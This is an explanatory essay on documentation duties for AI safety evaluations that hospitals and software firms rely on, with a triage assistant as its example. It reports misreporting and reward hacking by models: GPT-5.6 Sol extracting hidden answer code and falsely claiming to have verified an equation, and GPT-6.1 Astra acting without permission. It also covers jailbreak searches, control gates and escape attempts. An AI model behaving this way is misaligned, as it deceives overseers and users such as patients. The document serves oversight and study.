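# Documentation and record-keeping duties for AI safety evaluations that downstream deployers rely on

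## What is a safety evaluation record, and who relies on it?

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, in order to judge a risk. The company that trains a general-purpose model runs many of these tests before release and may let a few outside groups run their own. The evaluation record is the stored evidence of a test: the configuration, the inputs and outputs, the scoring, the results, and who did what and when. Companies that build products on the model, and organisations that use those products, seldom see this evidence and instead read documents that the developer wrote from it.

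A software firm might sell a hospital a patient-triage assistant. A patient types in symptoms, and the assistant asks questions, advises how soon to seek care, and writes a short summary for the nurse. The assistant runs on a general-purpose language model that another developer trained and the firm rents through an API, an interface for sending text to the model and getting text back. If the assistant tells a patient who is having a stroke to lie down and wait, the fault could be in the model, the firm's instructions to it, or the hospital's use of the assistant.

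### Developer, downstream provider, deployer

The company that trained and tested the model is the developer (EU law calls it the provider of the model). The software firm is a downstream provider because it builds another company's model into its own product. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

These labels depend on what a company does, so one company can have several. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced a range of healthcare products and named firms such as Abridge and Ambience that build clinical tools on its API. OpenAI is a developer in relation to those firms. In the same announcement, it offered hospitals its own finished product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, for which it also fills the software firm's role. An executive of Boston Children's Hospital mentioned the hospital's earlier work with a "custom OpenAI-powered solution". If hospital staff built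 that tool, the hospital was both a downstream provider and a deployer.

Real chains can have more than three links. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that a firm may get its model from a hosting company or a model hub, so its only contract may be with a company that ran none of the tests. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues observe in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that participants typically know their direct suppliers, sometimes know those suppliers' suppliers, and generally do not know the whole chain. They also found that explanations of a model's decisions lost fidelity as the chains grew longer and wider. Test results are a different kind of information, but they are unlikely to be passed along much more faithfully.

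Developers and deployers also tend to mean different things by safety. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) uses "upstream safety" for questions about the model's capabilities and how to shape its development so that it stays safe or in line with human values. Downstream safety starts from a particular use and traces how a failure there would cause harm. For example, whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen is an upstream question, while whether the triage assistant asks a dizzy patient about weakness on one side of the body is a downstream one. The developer's records mostly answer upstream questions, so they leave out much of what the hospital needs to know.

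### From transcript to customer summary

Public records from two stages of one 2026 evaluation show some of the losses. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how far AI systems can work unaided, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. About two weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its model report for the release. A model report is the document in which a developer summarizes its evaluations and its reasons for release; companies often call the public version a system card. Medical results pass through the same stages as these software results.

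Each attempt at a task produces a transcript, the sequence of the model's inputs and outputs. A transcript can have gaps. Instructions reach the model from the benchmark, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop) and the model's provider. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, warn that it can be hard to reconstruct what the model actually saw. The transcript includes the model's private reasoning only if the developer supplies it. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the same model, had the full reasoning for it but not for the two older models it used as a comparison.

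A log adds timestamps, token counts, error codes and scores to the transcript, and the evaluator then cleans it. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend removing incomplete runs and filtering out personal information. This is sensible for analysis, but a later reader can no longer tell whether the missing runs crashed because of a faulty test machine or because the model did something odd. Dubois and colleagues also consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset, and suggest using samples and automated scans. In their worked example, a set of hacking exercises with unexpectedly low scores, they read some transcripts and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search missed some of these refusals. The refusals partly explained the low scores, but someone who saw only the scores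 could not have known this.

The step from log to score probably loses the most information. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. If METR counts such attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, the estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A reader who sees only one of these numbers cannot tell that the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

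Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs of a benchmark that simulates airline customer service and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average score of 13 agents (the share of tasks an agent completes on all five tries) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Two models with roughly equal scores differed about fourfold in how easily a customer could talk them into breaking company policy. For an assistant that faces insistent patients, that difference would matter more than the score.

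The system card gives METR's evaluation one paragraph. In it, OpenAI reports that the model cheated unusually often, that METR did not consider the result robust, and that METR judged the model unable to fully automate AI research. OpenAI adds its own explanation, that the cheating may come from training meant to make the model more persistent. The paragraph omits all three estimates, but the card links to METR's account, which includes them. That account went through OpenAI's communications and legal review before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. When OpenAI runs a test itself, there is no outside evaluator to publish a second account.

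A model report may rest on, or feed into, a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use the term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It has four parts:

- objectives, which state what must hold for the system to count as safe enough;
- arguments that the objectives hold;
- evidence for the arguments;
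- a scope, which states the conditions under which all this is valid.

In one sketch of a safety case, risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluation reports with their scripts. The developer must write a new case once later improvements use up a stated margin. Test results alone do not qualify as a safety case without an explanation of why they are sufficient.

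A safety case can leave out the doubt attached to each piece of evidence. In such a case, METR's finding would support the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot automate AI research. But METR's own measurement had failed, so it based that judgement on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Citing only "independent evaluation" would therefore overstate the support for the claim. The nearest equivalent to a safety case that OpenAI describes is an internal Safeguards Report, which informed its decision to release the models. The public card includes a summary of the report, without details that might help attackers.

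What a hospital's purchasing team reads about a model usually omits tests like METR's entirely. OpenAI's January announcement about the earlier GPT-5.2 models is a typical example. In it, OpenAI refers to "physician-led testing across benchmarks and real workflows", compares models on part of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations marked using rubrics written by physicians, and warns that the scores are not percentage accuracy. The system card gives more detail, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, after an adjustment for answer length, against 51.8 for GPT-5.5. The hospital still cannot work out from this how often the model would tell someone with an emergency to stay at home.

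### What the firm and the hospital can test themselves

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compares two triage tools on 10,030 past emergency cases. One was a prompted language model, and the other added fixed rules. The prompted tool rated 13.1% of cases as less urgent than they were, compared with 29.8% for the rule-augmented tool. Among patients in the most urgent category, the figures were 67.1% and 85.1%. The researchers also ran 40 written cases 20 times each. The rule-augmented tool gave the same urgency level every time, while the prompted tool gave its most frequent answer in 85% of runs on average. A firm that tested only for consistency would therefore have picked the tool that underrated urgency more often.

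Outsiders can compare the underlying models too. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 of them on staged patient messages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of cases, even with a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented.

Other questions depend on things that only the developer has, though it can let outside evaluators in to answer some of them.

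| Question | Who can answer it | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant underrate an emergency? | Firm, hospital | Past cases of known urgency |
| Does the same patient get the same advice twice? | Firm, hospital | Repeated runs |
| Does the assistant ask enough before it advises? | Firm, hospital | Staged cases and clinicians' ratings |
| Does it suit this hospital's patients, and do nurses catch its mistakes? | Hospital | Local cases and a supervised trial |
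| What can the model do with its safeguards off? | Developer | A version that ordinary customers do not get |
| How hard did testers try to bring out its abilities, and which runs did they drop? | Developer | The full logs |
| Did the test questions leak into the training data? | Developer | The training data |
| Did the model's reasoning show that it recognised the test? | Developer | The raw reasoning |
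| Which version did the tests cover, and what has changed since? | Developer | The version history |

Some of the developer's part of the table is relevant to a triage desk. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a case in which the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. An assistant that writes summaries for nurses could similarly report asking a question it never asked. The firm could test its product for this, but it is much more likely to think of doing so if the developer has recorded the behaviour and passed it on.

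### Why they cannot repeat the rest

The most obvious reason deployers rely on others' safety evaluations is cost. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. No hospital could repeat that, and it would be wasteful for thousands of customers to try. Independent evaluators could in principle spread the cost. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests they may not because, although every actor in the supply chain depends on evaluation, evaluators' pay is typically out of proportion to the value others get from their measurements.

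Customers also lack the right access. For its evaluation, METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. A customer who repeated those tests on the model as OpenAI serves it would be testing the model and safeguards together, and couldn't tell from a good score which of them was responsible.

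Some test material has to stay secret. OpenAI wrote four scenarios for novel biological threats and showed them only to selected third parties because the details could be hazardous. Harmless material can also need protection. Hua and colleagues keep 134 of their 269 final test rounds under controlled access to limit leakage.

Models also change quickly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.3 Instant to March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant to May. In August OpenAI began to replace GPT-5.5 Instant too. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August update, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were then in use, a new one in ChatGPT and the July one in OpenAI's coding and work products. A test result filed under "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not identify which version was tested. These examples come from OpenAI's own apps, and a firm that buys API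 access may be able to stay on one version for a while. But it eventually has to move, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break a downstream product in ways that the downstream firm cannot reverse.

### Test records and logs of use

Dubois and colleagues use "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates. This includes both pre-release test records and logs of live use, which the hospital should keep apart. A pre-release test record covers inputs that a tester chose, often with known right answers, and the developer or its evaluator holds it. A log of live use covers real patients, usually without known right answers, and either the firm or the hospital may hold it. OpenAI's June post on health contains figures of both kinds. A panel of physicians compared answers across 3,500 reviewed responses, and monitors on live traffic showed that the rate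 of health responses with a flagged factual issue fell by 71% in two months. Live figures are valuable, but they are available only after patients have received the answers.

Test records and logs of use can overlap. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested it on logs of use by having it write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations. But the hospital can arrange to keep logs of its own system, while it can't produce the developer's test records. The problem of relying on another party's records therefore mainly concerns test records, though logs of use also matter where a law links the two.

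The hospital's position raises four questions. Are these records themselves safety controls, so that a missing or wrong record makes harm more likely, or do they only document other controls? What should rules require a developer to record, keep and show to others? How can a software firm or a hospital check a record it did not make, about a model whose internals it cannot inspect? And how can regulators, customers or injured patients enforce a duty to keep honest records once someone has broken it?

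## Is a safety record itself a safety control?

A safety control is a measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm. A filter that stops the triage assistant from telling a stroke patient to lie down is a control. The record of testing that filter may also be a control, depending on how people use it. A workable criterion is whether a missing or false record would change a decision.

Suppose the model's developer doesn't release any version to customers until the head of safety has read the logs of the emergency-advice tests. The logs are then a control, because the release waits if they are missing, and if someone has deleted the worst transcripts, she may approve a model that she would otherwise have held back. If the developer instead releases on a fixed date and an engineer files the logs a week later, they may still be useful, but losing them would not have changed the release.

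Missing records and false records are separate problems, since a rule can detect one and not the other. A release checklist with a box for "evaluation report attached" will hold up a release that has no report, but it will pass one whose report is empty or doctored. Because the checklist does sometimes stop a release, it is easy to mistake for a working control.

The test applies to a particular decision, so the same logs can be a safety control on the developer's release without affecting the hospital's purchase. Unless the hospital has its own rule, such as not deploying a system without certain results, the developer's records protect patients only by influencing the developer's decisions. Buhl and colleagues' proposal for safety cases does not close this gap, because it excludes firms that build products on frontier systems.

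### Stopping, triggering and explaining

People use safety records to stop a release or deployment, to trigger a later check, and to explain an accident afterwards.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Test results evidently changed this decision. How much the written record contributed is harder to judge, because researchers also raised their concerns internally and might have prevailed without a complete record.

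A triggering record prompts someone to check for a problem. When the developer sends the triage firm a note that the model has changed, the firm reruns its test cases. The rerun finds the fault, but it would not have happened without the note.

If a patient dies after bad advice, the logs can help show where the fault lay, but that explanation comes too late for the patient. It matters to the family, and it may protect later patients, though only if someone then changes the product. Staff may also take more care when they know a record will remain after they leave, but probably only if they expect somebody to read it. Explanation therefore prevents harm only through a further decision, whereas stopping and triggering can prevent it directly.

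### The door plug

The clearest evidence that a missing record can lead to an accident comes from aviation. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, came off the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, in 2025.

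The fuselage had reached Boeing's factory with four bolts securing the plug. Boeing staff found faults in five nearby rivets, so Boeing personnel removed the bolts and opened the plug to give a supplier's workers access to the rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record to document which parts had come off and to specify the work and quality signoffs needed to restore the installation, but nobody created one. Someone later closed the plug without its bolts. NTSB's press release, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, states that the absence of proper documentation "meant no quality assurance inspection of the plug closure occurred".

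A removal record could not have held the plug in place, but it was a safety control because it should have prompted an inspector to check for the bolts.

The airline had little chance of catching the mistake. It had taken delivery of the plane about three months earlier, and the plug moved up by fractions of an inch over the flights that followed. NTSB's measurements showed that the visible gap would grow by only about half an inch before a plug came free. Investigators could see the difference when they compared the two positions, but NTSB concluded that a crew member on a routine walkaround would not readily have noticed it. The hospital is in a similar position, because it can examine the assistant every day and still not see what someone at the developer left undone.

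However, NTSB identified the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the parts-removal process consistently, rather than the missing record itself. The written procedure was hard to use and had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years. Boeing had made corrections that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted, but they had not worked. Nobody on duty when the plug was opened or closed had experience with that task. The accident therefore supports the view that a record can be a control, but this control had been unreliable for a decade, and the FAA knew about at least some of the problems.

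The design also had a weakness that AI developers could easily repeat. A missing removal record looked the same as no removal, so it didn't stop the work. Boeing's second process, for documenting deferred work, might have given staff another chance to notice the missing bolts, but they applied it incorrectly. In AI testing, if testers write up only the runs they think matter, an omitted run looks like one that never happened. If the developer changes the model without a change note, the triage firm will assume it is still using the version it tested.

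The records were also of little help in explaining the accident. None of the personnel said they knew who had opened the plug, and investigators had to work partly from photographs and marks on the recovered metal. The NTSB renewed its call for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders, because two-hour recorders keep overwriting audio that investigators need.

### Records as conditions in AI rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI classes some record-keeping as a way of reducing systemic risk, alongside model guardrails and protection against theft. The Code is a voluntary rulebook that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its glossary, in the unofficial full-text copy that Zacherl (2025) published as *Code of Practice*, divides mitigations for systemic risk into safety, security and governance mitigations. Governance mitigations cover Commitment 1, on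 adopting a risk framework, and Commitments 7 to 10, on model reports, responsibility for risk, serious incidents and additional documentation.

The classification alone is weak evidence. Commitment 8 is mostly about responsibility, resources and a healthy risk culture rather than documentation. The other commitments vary in how directly they could prevent harm. A model report must reach the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, before the model goes on the market, and the developer must separately decide whether the risk is acceptable enough to proceed. A report that informs this decision can stop a release, and an incident report can trigger an investigation. But developers may wait for a request from the AI Office before compiling some of the Commitment 10 information, and if they compile it after the release, it can hardly have affected that release.

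OpenAI has proposed tying permission to continue training more directly to a document. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which software scores the model's attempts at tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI added that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it described this as an "aspirational north star" and did not propose requiring it.

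*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader of the run is responsible for the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an important alert in time.

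As written, this design passes the test for a control, because the run should not continue without the documentation and should pause if the documentation turns out to be wrong. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they covered reinforcement learning and left out both internal and external deployment, so they did not cover the decision that most concerns the hospital.

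OpenAI has since described a wider set of gates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also says these requirements slow its releases, as one would expect if they affect decisions. A run halted because a document was missing would be stronger evidence that they do. The Astra decision is not an example, since bad results stopped that release.

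According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want such a condition to apply across the industry, with companies demonstrating adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A threshold based on those values would depend on a record that only the regulated company could check.

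### The worry about paper safety

The main objection to record-keeping duties is that organisations can produce excellent documents without making anything safer. The best-known case is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had let the aircraft's safety case become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the safety case missed dangers that a careful analysis should have caught.

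This may have been worse than having no safety case, because a missing document can prompt questions, while a finished one gives busy people a reason to stop asking them. The same could happen at the hospital if a long model report led the purchasing team to skip its own trial.

Safety engineers call this "paper safety", which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a bureaucratic exercise in which a safety case merely confirms that a system is safe. They also cite an older complaint about safety-case "shelf-ware", documents that sit unused once someone has approved the system. Some AI researchers have a similar worry. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Part of the problem is that a team starting from the sentence "this model is safe to release"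 will tend to look for evidence that supports it.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that the people who write AI safety cases have borrowed the name from engineering without enough of the method. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification works only if they also adopt those industries' techniques. Otherwise, we can learn little about AI from whatever success those industries have had.

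Their central example is timing. In the established industries, developers work on a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Much of the AI literature concentrates on deployment, when a developer argues that the finished model is safe because tests found no serious problem. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They also criticise a published AI template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

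OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of this complaint because they apply during training. But thezvi doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This is sensible because if staff record only successful escapes, reviewers will see no incidents for a model that repeatedly tried to escape and failed.

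#### Can a better method prevent it?

Feakins and colleagues accept that the AI literature contains rigorous evaluations and does not set out to produce confirmatory documents. To address paper safety, they would keep safety cases but build them out of risk management. The developer identifies hazards, tries to remove them, reduces those it cannot remove, and keeps a hazard log of what still needs doing. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Because the written argument draws on these decisions as they happen, it is harder to write it afterwards to defend a release that everyone already wants.

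Assurance 2.0, a method that computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, addresses confirmation bias more directly. The people making a safety case must search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim could be false or a step in the argument could fail, and must record and investigate each one. The case is ready only when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. OpenAI's written dissent is a simpler version of the same idea.

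These are good suggestions for writing a better safety case, but they are less convincing as evidence that better cases prevent accidents. Feakins and colleagues note that the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had cases in a standard graphical notation. That shows wide adoption, but the Nimrod had a safety case too. A team could also fill in a list of defeaters as mechanically as any other form, choosing doubts that it already knows how to dismiss.

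The objection and the argument for treating records as controls are more compatible than they seem. Expecting less of the document would not have helped with either the Nimrod or the door plug. The Nimrod's safety case failed because people did not use it to find out whether the aircraft was safe, and the door-plug record failed because nobody created it.

### How much a gate would catch

An invented example gives a sense of how good the records and their readers need to be. Suppose that 5% of planned releases carry a disqualifying test result, one that should stop the release under the developer's own rules. The release gate works only if the record is complete, authentic, read and acted on. Give each condition a probability of 0.9 and let them be independent. The share of bad releases that the gate catches is then:

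0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%

The gate misses the other 34%, which is 1.7% of all planned releases. Out of 1,000 planned releases, 50 should be stopped, but the gate stops about 33 and lets 17 through. This is clearly better than having no gate, but worse than one might expect from four steps that each work 90% of the time. For the gate to catch 90% of the bad releases, each step would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

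| Assumption | Bad releases caught | Planned releases that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions at 0.9 | 66% | 1.7% |
| One condition made certain, the rest at 0.9 | 73% | 1.4% |
| All four at 0.99 | 96% | 0.2% |
| Record read half the time, the rest at 0.9 | 36% | 3.2% |
| No reader | 0% | 5% |

The last row is the arithmetic of shelf-ware. However complete and authentic a record is, it stops no releases if nobody reads it.

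Adding reviewers helps, but the quality of the record limits how much. Suppose three reviewers each have a veto, as in OpenAI's guidelines, and each independently reads the record with probability 0.9 and, having read it, acts with probability 0.9. If the record is incomplete or false 19% of the time, they would block about 80% of bad releases, and adding more reviewers could not raise that above 81%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since three executives at one company share the same deadline and much of the same information.

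Independence between the four conditions matters less than one might fear, because the gate catches between 60% and 90% of bad releases however the failures overlap. It catches 60% if the four kinds of failure never occur together and 90% if they always do.

More seriously, 0.9 may be too high for the releases that should be stopped. A developer has a strong reason to leave out a result that would cost it months of revenue, and little reason to leave out a reassuring one. If completeness and action each fall to 0.6 when the result is bad, the gate catches only 29% of the releases it should stop, and 3.5% of all planned releases go ahead when they shouldn't. A developer that measured how well its gate worked on ordinary releases would miss this.

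The example also covers only dangers that a test has found. METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader could have learned of the uncertainty from a complete and honest record of the attempt, but that record could not have supplied the missing result.

Finally, the hospital should not treat the developer's gate as a substitute for its own checks. Suppose the hospital's supervised trial would catch 70% of bad models. If the two checks are independent, about 0.5% of models would be bad and get past both. If the hospital dropped its trial because the developer had a gate, that figure would go back up to 1.7%, slightly worse than the 1.5% with the trial alone.

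### What control status would demand

If a developer calls a record a safety control, it should maintain that record as it would any other control. This takes enough effort that the developer should probably be selective. Most logs do not need this level of maintenance, but a log does if a release decision or a later check depends on it.

Such a record needs an owner, a named person who is responsible for its completeness and has the authority to get missing material from other teams. It also needs a deputy in case the owner is away. Boeing's procedure assigned particular technicians to open door plugs, but none of them was working when someone closed this one. For the triage assistant, the developer would own the model's test record, the software firm would own the record of its instructions and product tests, and the hospital would own its decision to accept them both.

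The record also needs change control. Any change to the model, its safeguards or the test set-up should reopen the record, and someone should decide which tests to repeat. Corrections should leave the earlier version readable. OpenAI's guidelines go some way towards this by recommending write-once storage for its agents' transcripts, which The Indian Express explains is partly meant to prevent accidental edits. However, this storage protects only the runs that staff save.

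The developer should also test the record periodically. It might ask someone outside the team to reconstruct an old release decision from the file alone, or plant a known fault to see whether reviewers notice. Counting repeat failures would also have been informative at Boeing, where the removal procedure had ten years of known compliance problems. Outsiders can do some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, whose work it says will complement its safety cases. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

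Most importantly, work has to stop when the record is missing. The people at the gate should start from a list of the tests they expect and treat any gap as a failure. Otherwise, a dropped run looks the same as one that never took place. In the invented example, if every gap were visible and stopped the release, incomplete records would no longer limit the gate, and it would catch 73% of bad releases. It would also delay some sound releases. If their records were also incomplete a tenth of the time, 9.5% of all planned releases would be sound ones waiting for someone to finish the file.

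Some delays would be dangerous. If the update with the missing record fixes a fault in how the assistant handles strokes, holding it back would leave patients with the faulty version. A stop rule therefore has to specify what happens in the meantime. The hospital could return to the last version with a complete record, or have nurses take the triage calls until the file is ready. If the hospital installs the update anyway, a named person should sign for the exception and set a deadline for the missing tests.

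## What must a record contain before someone else can rely on it?

A record must let someone who did not run the test work out which conclusions the result supports. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave safe advice in every simulated emergency. Before a hospital can rely on that claim, it needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, what instructions the model had, how many emergencies the test included, and who decided that the advice was safe.

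Several groups have published lists of what evaluators should report. The most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for model reports with 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the model to perform, the scores, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Meeting the minimum version of a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the full version earns one. The information must be in the model report itself, so a report that omits human experts' scores gets no credit for them even if the benchmark's designers published them elsewhere.

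STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a bad test could score highly if the developer described it well. A high score means an expert reader could find the test's flaws, and a purchasing team should not take the score as a sign that the model is safe.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists deployers among the draft's intended users and invites comments from procurement specialists. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the practices include defining a test's purpose, documenting its settings and qualifying the claims evaluators make from it. Evaluators should also consider publishing the result for each question alongside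 the total. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft with advice for third-party evaluators. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU. The guide mostly covers tests of capability and leaves out tests of safeguards and of what a model tends to do. This is a large omission for a triage desk, because a model may be able to recognise a stroke from a full description and still tend not to ask the question that would reveal one.

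### The fields and the mistakes they prevent

The table combines these lists, adds some items, and applies them to the simulated emergencies. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the patient's first message. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability.

| Field | What the record should give | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
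| Model version | Exact version, and whether customers get the same one | July's result covers August's model |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | The model lacks an ability that a filter was hiding |
| Tools and system prompt | The full text and settings, or a close description | The model will act the same under the firm's instructions |
| Elicitation | Prompts, attempts allowed, reasoning effort, each adjustment | A weak attempt shows a weak model |
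| Tasks | Number, source, how testers chose them, an example with an answer | A quiz on medical facts measured triage |
| Number of runs | Distinct cases, and repeats of each | No failures means almost no risk |
| Scoring | Marking rules, who or what marked, agreement with experts | A lenient marker's score reflects good advice |
| Human baseline | Who took the same test, and how they did | A score of 60% is good, or bad |
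| Uncertainty | An interval, and which sources of error it covers | A model with 87% is better than one with 83% |
| Failed or discarded runs | How many, why, and the score with them included | A fault never occurred |
| Sample transcripts | A random sample, plus the failures | A right answer came from sound behaviour |
| Conditions for lapse | Changes or findings that end the conclusion | The result still holds after an update |

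McCaslin and colleagues say developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without them approximates what a malicious user could get after a jailbreak, while testing with them is closer to what customers receive. The version with safeguards sometimes scores higher on dangerous tasks, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable. The label "safeguards off" therefore doesn't guarantee that testers saw the model at its most capable.

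Elicitation can make a model look less capable or more capable than it will be in use. If a developer wants to show that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, a half-hearted attempt to elicit that help will give a reassuring result. If it wants to show that the model gives good emergency advice, a heavily tuned prompt may give a score that the model won't match in the hospital. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends documenting every adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see whether the testers stopped adjusting as soon as they got an answer they liked.

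Small choices about tasks and scoring can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a test of troubleshooting in virology labs, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format where the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's report did name its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But few readers would have guessed from the name that the easier format might not separate the two models.

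The baseline matters just as much. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues disclose that this comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did.

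Another language model often marks open-ended answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated markers recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. If the developer's own model marked the triage advice, the hospital should want to know how often physicians agreed with its marks on a sample of answers.

Transcripts can reveal faults that scores were not designed to catch. The Princeton researchers had a language model check full transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, but the final accuracy scores did not show this. In the triage case, a transcript could show that the model sent a patient to hospital for the wrong reason, and might not have done so if the patient had described the symptoms differently.

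### When the hospital runs a different configuration

Even a complete record describes a configuration that the hospital probably does not use. The differences might look like this:

| Setting | Developer's test | Hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | July version | August version |
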